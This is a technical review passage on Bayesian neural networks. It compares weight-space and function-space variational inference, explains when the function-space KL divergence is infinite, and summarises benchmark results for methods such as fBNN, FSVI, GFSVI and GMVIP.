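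For continuous redundancies the penalty is not constant, but a richer variational family can avoid it. Kurle and colleagues average a mean-field Gaussian approximation of the likelihood over all the transformations that leave the likelihood unchanged, then multiply the result by the prior. In the averaging model, this yields the exact posterior, as does using a full covariance matrix.

Their general result requires transformations that preserve volume, such as permutations and translations. ReLU rescaling usually changes volume. For example, doubling a unit's three incoming weights and halving its one outgoing weight multiplies volumes by four, so the result does not cover that rescaling.

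Another option is to give most weights no distribution. Dusenberry and colleagues (2020) fit each weight matrix as a point estimate and put a distribution only on two vectors, whose outer product perturbs the matrix. Kurle and colleagues argue that this avoids the usual invariances. It does introduce a new one, since doubling one vector and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, but this adds one redundant dimension per layer instead of one per hidden unit.

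Pal and Rai also accept the principle behind the function-space argument, which is that a quantity that can change while the function stays the same is a property of the chosen weights, not of what the network has learned. But they make their correction in weight space, by changing the prior.

Redundancy alone therefore does not make it necessary to compare functions. The better reason to compare them is that all these repairs need a list of the redundancies, and nobody has a complete list for deep ReLU networks. A divergence between functions removes every redundancy, including those nobody has identified.

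Changing the divergence does not enlarge the variational family. Mean-field Gaussians on the weights induce the same set of distributions on functions whichever divergence the optimiser uses. If none of these distributions resembles the posterior on functions, the approximation will be poor even with a better objective.

### The other motive: choosing a prior

Most papers on function-space inference start from a different problem, which is that nobody knows how to express beliefs about a function as a prior on weights. This problem is the main motivation for *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024).

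Their preferred alternative is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a covariance function, or kernel, specify it completely. One can choose a kernel that makes the function smooth, or one that makes it repeat with a given period. An isotropic Gaussian on the weights offers no comparable control. Sun and colleagues add that a prior on functions does not depend on the network's size, so enlarging the network does not change the inference problem.

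Redundancy and the choice of prior are separate problems. Rudner and colleagues compare functions, which removes the penalty for redundancy, but they still induce the prior from a distribution on weights. Cinquin and Bamler object that this leaves the prior as hard to specify as before.

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes the opposite course. The method keeps the weight-space KL divergence and adds a penalty R(w) for functions that violate the desired prior. This is equivalent to using the weight prior

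p̃(w) ∝ p(w) exp(−λR(w)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If R depends on the weights only through the function, it multiplies the prior by the same factor throughout an equivalence class. The proportions within the class do not change, so the within-class KL remains in full.

### The KL divergence between random functions

A distribution on functions usually has no density, because an infinite-dimensional space has no equivalent of ordinary volume. It does have probabilities for sets of functions, and the KL divergence needs only those. Let Q and P be two distributions on functions. If every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then a density ratio dQ/dP exists, and

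KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log dQ/dP].

Otherwise the divergence is infinite.

Nobody can evaluate this expression directly for a neural network. Sun and colleagues proved a theorem that relates it to ordinary KL divergences:

KL(Q ‖ P) = sup_X KL(Q_X ‖ P_X).

Here X is a finite list of inputs, and Q_X and P_X are the joint distributions of the function's values at those inputs. The supremum (least upper bound) is taken over all such lists, of any length.

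By the data processing inequality, no finite list can give more than the full divergence, because reading off a function's values at X discards the rest of the function. The harder part is to show that finite lists come arbitrarily close to it. The proof has three steps:

1. The KL divergence between any two distributions is the supremum of the divergences one obtains by dividing the space into finitely many sets and comparing their probabilities.
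2. Each set of functions to which the theory assigns a probability depends on the function's values at countably many inputs, so a finite division does too.
3. For countably many inputs, the divergence is the limit of the divergences on longer and longer finite lists.

Very few inputs may be enough to reach the supremum. For example, suppose f(x) = βx, with β ~ N(0, 0.1) under Q and β ~ N(0, 1) under P. At x = 0, f is zero under both distributions, so the divergence is zero. The value of f at any other single input determines β and gives the full 0.70 nats, so further inputs add nothing.

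Sun and colleagues also show that the training inputs are enough if Q is the exact posterior and P the prior. Once the function's values at the training inputs are known, the data add no information about it, so its values elsewhere have the same conditional distribution under the posterior as under the prior. An approximation need not have this property, and the set of inputs on which it differs most from the prior may include some far from the data.

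Any fixed list X gives at most the true divergence, so using it in place of the supremum overstates the function-space ELBO. If X contains all the training inputs, however, Sun and colleagues prove that the result is still a lower bound on the log evidence. It equals

log p(D) − KL(q_X ‖ p_X(· | D)),

where p_X(· | D) is the exact posterior of the values at X.

### When the divergence is finite

As explained earlier, if the approximation and the prior use the same architecture, a finite weight-space divergence guarantees a finite function-space divergence. Every mean-field Gaussian with positive variances has a finite weight-space divergence from an isotropic Gaussian prior.

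The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example of one slope written with two weights, suppose the approximation fixes δ, the difference between the weights, at exactly zero. The prior gives probability zero to δ = 0, so the weight-space divergence is infinite. But the function depends only on β, so the function-space divergence is still 0.70 nats.

Cinquin and Bamler found that training can be unstable even with a shared architecture. They attribute this to rounding errors, which can make the computed distributions cover slightly different sets of functions even though the exact distributions cover the same set.

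### Why a Gaussian process prior makes it infinite

A two-dimensional example from Cinquin and Bamler shows the source of the trouble. Let P be a standard Gaussian on the plane, and let Q have standard deviation 1 in one direction and s in the other. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = ½(s² − 1 − log s²).

This is 4.1 nats for s = 0.01 and 13.3 nats for s = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as Q collapses onto a line. The line has probability zero under P, so at s = 0 no density ratio exists.

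The same problem arises when a neural network with finitely many weights is compared with a Gaussian process. For example, the straight line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x has two weights, and its values at 0, 1 and 2 always satisfy f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 0. A Gaussian process with a full-rank covariance at these inputs satisfies this equation with probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite for every distribution on w₁ and w₂.

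Burt and colleagues prove the general result. They call a Gaussian process non-degenerate if it has a full-rank covariance on arbitrarily long lists of inputs. For a model with k weights, choose k + 1 such inputs:

1. The model's values at these inputs form the image of a k-dimensional space inside a (k + 1)-dimensional one.
2. This image has zero volume if each output is locally Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that small changes in the weights change it at a bounded rate. ReLU, tanh and logistic networks satisfy this. Continuity would not be enough, because some continuous curves fill a square.
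3. The Gaussian process has a density at the chosen inputs, so the image has probability zero under the process and probability one under the model.

The divergence is infinite in both directions, whatever the distribution on the weights. Maximising the ELBO is then meaningless, because it equals minus infinity for every candidate.

Other f-divergences do not help, because any f-divergence between two distributions takes its maximum value when they put all their probability on disjoint sets. With the total variation distance, for example, the objective is finite, but the divergence term equals 1 for every candidate and so cannot be used to rank them.

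An infinite divergence does not imply a poor approximation. Suppose Q is the same zero-mean Gaussian process as P, except that all its variances and covariances are 10% larger. At n inputs where the covariance has full rank, the KL divergence is

(n/2)(1.1 − 1 − log 1.1) ≈ 0.0023n nats.

It has no upper limit as n grows, even though the standard deviation of every prediction differs by less than 5%. Burt and colleagues also point out that models with finitely many parameters can approximate Gaussian processes well, and cite random Fourier features, which do this successfully with a finite set of waves.

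Sun and colleagues warned that the function-space divergence may be infinite, and proposed limiting X to a fixed size to keep the objective well defined. Strictly, this fails for ReLU networks, even with only two inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, all the hidden units may be off at both inputs, and both outputs then equal the output bias. A Gaussian process whose values at the two inputs have a joint density gives equal values with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. But for 50 hidden units with standard Gaussian weights and biases, the probability that all are off at x = 1 and x = 2 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The samples used to estimate the divergence would in practice never include this event, so training can proceed as if the divergence were finite.

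### Two ReLU networks of different widths

The divergence can be infinite even if a neural network also supplies the prior. Burt and colleagues consider two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different numbers of units, where both weight distributions have densities. They prove the result by counting bends in the graph of the function. With one input, each unit adds one bend, at the point where the unit switches on or off. A bend disappears only if a weight is exactly zero or two bends coincide, and both have probability zero. So with probability one, a network with 50 units has exactly 50 bends and a network with 51 units has 51. For several inputs, the same argument applies along a line through the input space.

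The divergence is infinite even though the wider network can represent every function of the narrower one, for example by setting an outgoing weight to zero. This is because the wider network's prior gives such weight settings a total probability of zero. Burt and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for most pairs of different architectures. The result does not apply if the prior fixes the surplus unit's outgoing weight at zero.

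*Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) states that, in general, the divergence stays finite only if the approximating family is compatible with the prior. They are automatically compatible when both come from networks of the same architecture, but usually not when the prior on functions is chosen freely.

| Prior | Divergence between | Penalty for redundancy removed? | KL divergence |
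|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the weights | Weights | No | Finite |
| The same Gaussian, through the same architecture | Functions | Yes | Finite |
| Weights of a ReLU network of another width | Functions | Yes, in principle | Infinite |
| Non-degenerate Gaussian process | Functions | Yes, in principle | Infinite |

The redundancy argument therefore supports the second row, where the prior still comes from the weights. Wanting a better prior leads to the last row, where the KL divergence cannot serve as an objective. There, as Cinquin and Bamler put it, the ELBO becomes an infinitely loose bound on the log evidence.

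Burt and colleagues still consider it sensible to approximate the posterior on functions directly. They conclude that the task needs a different objective.

### Replacing the KL divergence

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022) proposed such an objective in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*. They built on work by Knoblauch and colleagues (2019), which treats Bayesian inference as an optimisation problem and allows measures of dissimilarity other than the KL divergence. The measure must be non-negative, and zero only if the two distributions are equal.

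Wild and colleagues choose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussian distributions on functions with means m_P and m_Q and covariance operators C_P and C_Q, its square is

W² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr(C_P) + tr(C_Q) − 2 tr[(C_P^½ C_Q C_P^½)^½].

If the covariances share axes, the last three terms reduce to the sum of squared differences between the standard deviations along each axis. A direction in which Q has no spread adds only the prior's variance in that direction, and the prior's variances have a finite sum. In the two-dimensional example, W² tends to 1 as s goes to zero, while the KL divergence tends to infinity.

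Redundant weights cause no problem in the version that uses a neural network. The network provides only the mean function, and a Gaussian process kernel provides the uncertainty. The weights have no distribution, so two weight settings that produce the same function always have the same loss, as in ordinary training.

However, minimising the expected negative log-likelihood plus W² no longer gives the Bayesian posterior, even when the variational family contains it. In the earlier example of a constant function f with prior N(0, 1) and ten observations equal to 1 with unit noise, the exact posterior has mean 0.91 and standard deviation 0.30. This objective gives mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.17, which is overconfident. The balance between the two terms also depends on the units of the targets. Measuring them in centimetres instead of metres multiplies W² by 10,000 but only adds a constant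 to the log-likelihood term.

Wild and colleagues acknowledge that a strict Bayesian must use the KL divergence. They defend the generalisation by arguing that real applications rarely satisfy the assumptions behind exact Bayesian inference, such as a well-specified prior and unlimited computing power. They note that their approximation makes every output Gaussian, with a single peak.

Cinquin and Bamler add a small constant γ to the variances of both Gaussian distributions in every direction, which keeps the KL divergence between them finite. As γ goes to zero, their divergence approaches the ordinary KL divergence wherever that is well defined. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) instead drops the finite-dimensional variational family and runs gradient descent directly on distributions over functions.

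## How function-space methods are computed and what they achieve

Nobody can calculate two of the quantities in the function-space ELBO for a general neural network: the density of the network's outputs at a list of inputs, and the supremum of the KL divergence over all such lists. Practical methods approximate both or change the problem to avoid them. The approximations remove most of the dependence on redundant weights, but they make the result depend on the inputs at which the practitioner compares functions.

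### Sampled inputs and estimated gradients

Sun and colleagues keep a mean-field Gaussian on the weights but never calculate its KL divergence from a weight prior. Their method, the functional Bayesian neural network (fBNN), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch (a small random subset) of training examples, plus some extra inputs from the region where predictions matter. Together these inputs form the list X.
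2. Draw several weight vectors from q and compute each network's outputs f_X at the inputs in X.
3. Estimate from these outputs the slope of log q_X, meaning how it changes as the outputs change. Do the same for log p_X, or calculate it exactly if the prior is a Gaussian process.
4. Use backpropagation to turn the difference between the slopes into a gradient for the means and standard deviations of the weights.
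5. Combine this with the gradient of the log-likelihood and update q.

Writing φ for the means and standard deviations, the gradient in step 4 is

∇_φ KL(q_X ‖ p_X) = E[ (∂f_X/∂φ)ᵀ (∇ log q_X(f_X) − ∇ log p_X(f_X)) ].

The formula requires only the gradient of log q_X, not the density itself. The spectral Stein gradient estimator approximates this gradient as a weighted sum of basis functions and estimates each coefficient by averaging over samples.

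The supremum is taken over lists of inputs, so Sun and colleagues first trained an adversary to find the list of inputs on which q and the prior differ most. The resulting networks generalised poorly. The divergence tends to be largest near the training data, so the adversary chose inputs there, and the networks were not trained to follow the prior elsewhere. Adding random inputs instead worked better.

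Redundant weights do not affect this objective, because it uses only the network's outputs. The choice of X does affect it, and the objective can exceed the log evidence if X leaves out training inputs. Suppose the prior gives a function independent N(0, 1) values at two inputs, and the data are ten observations at the first input, all equal to 1, with unit noise. If X contains only the second input, q can put all its probability on the value 1 at the first input without any penalty, which makes the objective 1.65 nats higher than the log evidence.

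A bound on the full log evidence requires X to contain every training input, but fBNN uses mini-batches. To reduce overfitting, fBNN also gives the KL term more weight than the ELBO does. With 1,000 training examples and mini-batches of 20, the weight is 50 times that in the ELBO. With this weighting, the objective is a lower bound on the log evidence of one mini-batch if the KL term is exact.

### Linearising the network

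Rudner and colleagues avoid estimating slopes from samples. They replace the network by its first-order expansion around the mean weights m:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x; m)(w − m),

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If q is Gaussian with covariance S, the approximate outputs at X are Gaussian too, with mean f(X; m) and covariance J S Jᵀ. The same expansion around the prior's mean gives a Gaussian for the prior. The KL divergence between the two has a closed form.

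At each training step, the algorithm draws several sets of context points, computes the divergence on each set and uses the largest value. The log-likelihood term still uses the original network. This method is usually called function-space variational inference (FSVI), although the term also describes the general approach.

Linearisation correctly gives equal divergences for the two approximations in the earlier two-weight ReLU example, which induce the same distribution on functions. At x = 1, the derivatives are (1, 1) for the first and (10, 0.1) for the second, but the linearised output variance J S Jᵀ is 0.02 for both, and the means also agree. The same holds for any permutation or rescaling, because the change in the derivatives offsets the change in the weights.

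Linearisation is accurate only when the weights have small variances. In the linear network w₁w₂x, two weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 give the slope a variance of 0.0201, and linearisation gives 0.02. Two weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as under a standard Gaussian prior, give the slope a variance of 1, but linearisation gives 0 because both derivatives are zero at the mean. The linearised prior therefore depends heavily on the point around which the network is linearised. Rudner and colleagues choose a prior that makes the predictions very uncertain at the context points.

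For large networks, they calculate the covariance only for the last layer and represent all earlier layers by a single random draw, which they acknowledge makes the estimator biased. The largest divergence over a few sampled sets cannot exceed the supremum for the linearised network, but linearisation can raise or lower the divergence, so the objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence.

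### Gaussian process priors

The same linearisation works with a Gaussian process prior if the divergence stays finite. Cinquin and Bamler keep it finite in their method, generalised function-space variational inference (GFSVI), by using the regularised KL divergence from earlier work by Minh Ha Quang. To estimate this divergence, they add γM to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices at M sampled inputs and apply the ordinary KL formula for two Gaussians. The error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√M. They also use the linearised network in the log-likelihood, which made training more stable in their experiments.

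The size of the penalty depends on γ, which is set to 10⁻¹⁰. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where q has no spread in one direction and the prior has variance 1, the regularised divergence is about 11 nats for γ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 5.3 nats for γ = 10⁻⁵. The penalty grows without limit as γ falls, and a larger γ weakens the influence of the prior. The objective is not an ELBO for the Gaussian process model; the true ELBO would be minus infinity.

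Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, apply the Laplace approximation instead. They train the network with the usual negative log-likelihood plus half the squared norm of f − μ. Here μ is the Gaussian process's mean function, and the norm is large for functions that its kernel makes implausible. The algorithm estimates the squared norm at context points C as

(f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ Σ(C, C)⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C)),

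where Σ is the kernel. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so a finite set of points again makes the penalty too small. The algorithm draws new points at every training step and uses a much larger set afterwards to fit the Gaussian.

Redundancy causes a different problem here because the objective depends only on the function. Rescaling a ReLU unit traces an infinitely long curve of weights along which the objective is constant, so without a weight prior the total probability can be infinite. Cinquin and colleagues therefore linearise the network around the trained weights and leave out directions that do not affect the linearised function.

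The prior precision on the weights is approximately JᵀΣ(C, C)⁻¹J. If a rescaling multiplies the weights by A, this matrix becomes A⁻¹(JᵀΣ(C, C)⁻¹J)A⁻¹, which is the transformation Pal and Rai designed their correction to achieve. To prevent exploding variances, the algorithm discards directions until the predictive variance at the context points is no larger than the prior's. This step weakens the invariance because a rescaling can change which directions are discarded.

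### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods represent the posterior with a collection of networks, called particles, instead of a parametric distribution. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) calculates how the particles' outputs should change at chosen evaluation points, then uses the derivatives J to convert those changes into weight updates. This requires a prior only on the outputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) also updates particles on sampled lists of inputs, and uses this approach for its simplicity and good uncertainty estimates. Neither method maximises an ELBO.

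*Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (GMVIP, October 2026) avoids a posterior on the weights altogether. To produce one function from the approximation, the algorithm

1. draws a function g from the prior, for example by drawing a network's weights from their prior
2. draws new values u for a fixed list Z of inducing inputs from a fitted Gaussian
3. corrects g so that it takes the values u at Z.

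The corrected function is

f(x) = g(x) + K(x, Z) K(Z, Z)⁻¹ [u − g(Z)],

where K is the prior covariance, estimated from many prior draws. For example, with one inducing input, suppose g is 0.5 there and u is 2. At another input where K(x, Z)K(Z, Z)⁻¹ is 0.6, the correction adds 0.9.

The prior in this method is constructed in the same way, with a fixed Gaussian for u. The KL divergence between the two distributions on functions is therefore exactly the divergence between the two Gaussians on u. Redundant weights add nothing to it, because the weights that define g keep their prior distribution. The method gives a valid lower bound, but for a surrogate prior. With enough draws to estimate K, the surrogate has the same mean and covariance as the original prior, though its other properties may differ.

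*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* adds a penalty to the weight-space ELBO. If the penalty is never negative, the result is also a lower bound for the model with the modified weight prior.

| Method | What the result still depends on | Lower bound on the log evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| fBNN | Sampled inputs and estimated slopes | Only if X includes all training inputs and the KL term is exact |
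| FSVI | Context points and the mean weights used for linearisation | Not guaranteed |
| GFSVI | Sampled inputs, the mean weights and γ | Not guaranteed |
| FSP-Laplace | Context points and the trained weights | No |
| Particle methods | Evaluation points and each particle's derivatives | No |
| GMVIP | Inducing inputs and the estimated prior covariance | Yes, for the surrogate prior |
| Weight-space ELBO with a function penalty | The full weight-space KL divergence | Yes, for the modified prior |

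### A benchmark without redundancy

Good predictions do not show that a method approximates the posterior well, because an error in the inference can compensate for a poor model. In 2020, Burt and colleagues therefore proposed testing methods on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is known. The model computes k fixed features of each input and sums them using Gaussian weights. If the features are linearly independent, different weights always give different functions, so the weight-space and function-space divergences are equal. Any difference between the results of an exact method and a function-space method must then come from the function-space method's approximations.

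They compared four ways of calculating the KL term:

- the exact divergence
- the divergence on one fixed list of inputs
- the divergence on a new random list at each step
- a new random list at each step, with slopes estimated by the spectral Stein method

The last of the four is close to fBNN but does not give the KL term extra weight. Burt and colleagues ran all four with full-covariance and mean-field Gaussians. Their synthetic problem had 20 features, 40 observations and lists of 10 inputs. For the real data sets, they used 100 features and lists of 80 inputs, half of them from the training data, and averaged over 20 runs.

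All three approximations overfitted. New random lists gave the closest match to the exact posterior. Estimating the slopes usually made the match worse, with a much larger KL divergence on the Boston and Concrete data sets.

For a fixed list A, Burt and colleagues derived an optimal mean:

μ = (ΦᵀΦ + σ²Π_A)⁺ Φᵀy

The rows of Φ are the features of the training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Π_A is the projection onto the directions in weight space that affect predictions at A. Exact inference uses the identity matrix instead of Π_A, so using a fixed list A applies the prior only in those directions and leaves maximum likelihood in the others.

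In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with standard Gaussian priors, unit noise and one observation of 2 at (0, 1), the exact posterior for w₂ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. If A contains only (1, 0), the divergence does not depend on w₂, so the optimum sets w₂ to exactly 2 with no uncertainty. With 100 features and a fixed list of 80 inputs, the divergence leaves at least 20 independent directions in weight space unpenalised. Redrawing the list at random eventually covers every direction, but the average divergence is still at most the exact divergence.

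### Results on regression and decision tasks

In 2019, Sun and colleagues compared fBNN with Bayes by Backprop, the standard weight-space method, on five small regression data sets. fBNN had the higher log probability per test target on four of them, including Yacht, where it scored −1.03 and Bayes by Backprop scored −2.41. On the fifth, Wine, fBNN was slightly worse, at −1.04 compared with −0.98. fBNN's prior was a Gaussian process that they had first fitted to the training data.

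Contextual bandits provide another comparison between fBNN and Bayes by Backprop. In these problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. Average regret, the reward lost relative to the best choices, was scaled so that random choice scores 100. When one hidden layer grew from 50 to 500 units, Bayes by Backprop's regret rose from 52.7 to 66.2, while fBNN's changed from 41.9 to 41.3. One would expect this pattern if redundancy harms wide networks. However, the Gaussian process that supplied fBNN's prior scored 41.7 by itself, so the prior may explain most of the advantage.

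In 2024, Cinquin and Bamler compared GFSVI with five other Bayesian neural network methods on eleven regression data sets. GFSVI had the best mean rank for log probability, 1.5, ahead of fBNN at 2.0, FSVI at 2.7 and mean-field weight-space inference at 3.5. The weight-space method was best on one data set, Wave.

The October 2026 comparison in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* uses smaller networks, with ten units in each of two layers. It reports the average negative log probability per test target, so lower numbers are better:

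| Data set | Mean-field on weights | fBNN | FSVI | GMVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.76 | 5.24 | 11.32 | 3.11 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 2.82 |
| Energy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 1.08 | 0.30 | 14.30 | 0.18 |
| Kin8nm | −0.98 | −1.04 | −1.09 | −1.26 |
| Naval | −2.80 | −6.42 | −6.41 | −7.12 |
| Power | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
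| Protein | 3.02 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.88 |

The first five data sets have fewer than 2,000 observations each, and FSVI did worse than the weight-space method on all of them. On Concrete and Energy, its average error was slightly smaller but its log probability was worse, which suggests overconfidence, as one would expect from Burt and colleagues' benchmark. Results on Yacht varied widely between runs. FSVI did better than the weight-space method on the four larger data sets.

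GMVIP had the best result of these four methods, or tied for it, on eight of the nine data sets. But it also tuned the prior to the training data, which the other three did not do in this comparison. On two much larger data sets, the four methods performed almost equally. For predicting the release year of songs, the negative log probabilities were 3.61 for the weight-space method, 3.60 for fBNN, 3.62 for FSVI and 3.61 for GMVIP. For flight delays, they ranged from 5.07 to 5.09.

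### Results on images

Rudner and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. They also tested whether its uncertainty reveals unfamiliar inputs by giving it photographs of house numbers. The detection score is the probability that such a photograph receives higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 test image, so guessing would give 50%.

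| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.19% | 0.043 | 94.65% |
| Mean-field on weights | 89.98% | 0.040 | 92.14% |
| Mean-field on weights, tempered | 90.87% | 0.048 | 91.82% |
| FSVI, single-colour context images | 93.35% | 0.034 | 94.76% |
| FSVI, CIFAR-100 context images | 93.57% | 0.026 | 98.07% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 95.13% | 0.019 | 98.04% |

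FSVI avoided the accuracy loss of the weight-space method. It was less accurate and less well calibrated than the ensemble, although an ensemble of FSVI networks reached 95.19% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.013. In a separate test on diagnosing eye disease from retinal scans, FSVI performed well, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, did better.

Later experiments found a smaller accuracy gap. On Fashion-MNIST, Cinquin and Bamler reported 91.3% for mean-field inference on the weights, 90.9% for FSVI and 91.0% for GFSVI, all with the same architecture. Rudner and colleagues had found FSVI ahead by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points on the same dataset. The weight-space method is therefore not always less accurate on images, and the size of FSVI's advantage depends on the experimental setup.

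### Redundancy, priors and context points

The choice of context images had little effect on FSVI's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but a large effect on detection. With single-colour images, the detection score was about the same as for ordinary training. Using CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other objects, raised the score by 3.3 percentage points. Both versions remove redundant weights from the objective in the same way, so redundancy cannot explain this increase.

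Experiments from 2024 on Fashion-MNIST separate the prior from the context points more clearly. Cinquin and Bamler and the *FSP-Laplace* team measured how accurately a single uncertainty threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar images. They drew context points either at random or from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters:

| Method | Prior | Random context | KMNIST context |
|---|---|---|---|
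| FSVI | Weights | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| fBNN | Gaussian process | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GFSVI | Gaussian process | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| FSP-Laplace | Gaussian process | 79.7% | 99.4% |

Mean-field inference on the weights scored 80.5% without any context points. Replacing its divergence with FSVI's therefore did not improve detection in this experiment, whereas a Gaussian process prior combined with suitable context points did. In Rudner and colleagues' own experiments, KMNIST context points also helped FSVI, raising its detection score for MNIST digits from 96.2% to 99.8%. They had chosen a weight prior that was very uncertain at the context points, which again suggests that the prior matters.

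The prior also explains why function-space methods do better when the practitioner knows something about the function. Sun and colleagues found that Bayes by Backprop could not fit 20 observations of a periodic function. Multiplying its KL term by 0.001 restored the fit but did not produce sensible predictions elsewhere. fBNN continued the periodic pattern only when its prior had a periodic kernel. When Cinquin and Bamler predicted ocean currents from 20 measurements, GFSVI with a prior based on fluid physics had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.034 for FSVI. A Gaussian process without a neural network had a lower error still, at 0.013.

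Accuracy is harder to explain by the prior alone. A function-space method could fit better simply because it regularises less, since a finite list underestimates the divergence. The tempered weight-space method in the CIFAR-10 table is a partial test of this, because tempering usually means reducing the weight of the KL term. Tempering closed 0.9 points of the 3.4-percentage-point gap between the weight-space method and FSVI with single-colour context images, so weaker regularisation of the weights does not explain the whole gain, at least at the tempering strength that Rudner and colleagues used.

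Comparing FSVI with mean-field inference on the weights comes closest to isolating the effect of redundancy, because both can use a weight prior and the same variational family. FSVI had the higher log probability on eight of Cinquin and Bamler's eleven regression data sets, but on only four of the nine in the 2026 comparison. FSVI also linearises the network and penalises it only at context points, so the comparison does not isolate redundancy completely.

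A cleaner experiment would fix the prior on functions, the data and the variational family, and vary only the divergence and the number of redundant weights. Burt and colleagues' linear benchmark could be adapted for this by replacing each weight with a scaled sum of several weights. The function-space divergence would still have a closed form, so the experiment would need neither context points nor linearisation.

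## How much of the failure is due to redundant weights

Function-space methods replace the divergence and usually also the prior, so their results do not show how much redundancy contributes to the failures of mean-field inference. A more direct test is to keep inference in weight space and change only the redundancy. Researchers have removed weight symmetries before training, or undone them afterwards by reordering hidden units. If redundancy causes most of the underfitting, removing it should improve predictions a lot.

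### Sorting the hidden units

In *Improving the Identifiability of Neural Networks for Bayesian Inference* (2017), Pourzanjani, Jiang and Petzold proposed forcing each layer's biases into increasing order, which leaves only one ordering of the units. Each bias equals the previous one plus the exponential of a free parameter.

Sorting hidden units by bias can improve predictions only if the permuted copies overlap, and it works badly for units with similar biases. Kurle and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that sorting leaves the permutation symmetry mostly intact when the biases are near zero. If two units have biases of 0 and 0.01, exchanging all their other weights gives almost the same function, and the ordering constraint allows both versions.

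Their own remedy, the fixed connections mentioned earlier, multiplies the previous layer's values by a fixed random matrix and adds the result to each hidden layer. Reordering the units without changing the network's output would also require reordering that matrix, which training cannot change. The connections improved the fit, but the uncertainty away from the data was still poor. The connections also carry the input directly through all five layers, which could make training easier whether or not the units are interchangeable.

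### Networks built without symmetries

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested removing symmetries from larger networks. They fixed a few incoming weights of every hidden unit at random values, in different positions for each unit. Swapping two units would put the fixed weights in the wrong positions, so the swap is no longer a symmetry. They expect this to remove the ReLU rescaling symmetry too, but have not proved it.

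Measuring loss barriers tests the effect without Bayesian inference. A loss barrier is the amount by which the loss at a point between two trained networks exceeds the interpolation of their losses. For an ordinary ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier at the midpoint was 3.3. Fixing weights reduced it to 0.9. Fixing the biases instead, which should also distinguish the units, gave barriers of 3.8 to 10.6.

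The Gaussians fitted in the Bayesian experiments had a covariance equal to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-4 matrix, so some weights could be correlated. Each network was trained ten times. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary network first, then for the version with fixed weights. Losses and calibration errors were measured at the end of training, after 50 epochs (passes over the data).

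| Network | Training loss | Test loss | Calibration error | Accuracy after 25 epochs | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.34 / 1.31 | 1.24 / 1.22 | 0.039 / 0.042 | 52.9% / 54.2% | 56.4% / 57.1% |
| 16 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | 2.29 / 1.39 | 2.28 / 1.27 | 0.026 / 0.045 | 13.3% / 51.4% | 13.5% / 55.2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.045 / 0.044 | 72.4% / 73.6% | 82.0% / 81.9% |
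| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.052 / 0.049 | 59.9% / 63.2% | 75.7% / 77.4% |
| ResNet20 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 1.68 / 1.62 | 1.57 / 1.50 | 0.078 / 0.076 | 46.8% / 49.3% | 56.8% / 58.4% |
| ResNet20 with layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 1.97 / 1.91 | 1.88 / 1.82 | 0.090 / 0.086 | 37.2% / 39.0% | 50.0% / 51.2% |

In the five networks other than the 16-layer one, fixing weights improved the final accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. This advantage shrank by at least a third between epochs 25 and 50 in all five, and disappeared for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be faster training, because a bias in the ELBO itself would move the optimum, and its effect should remain however long training lasts.

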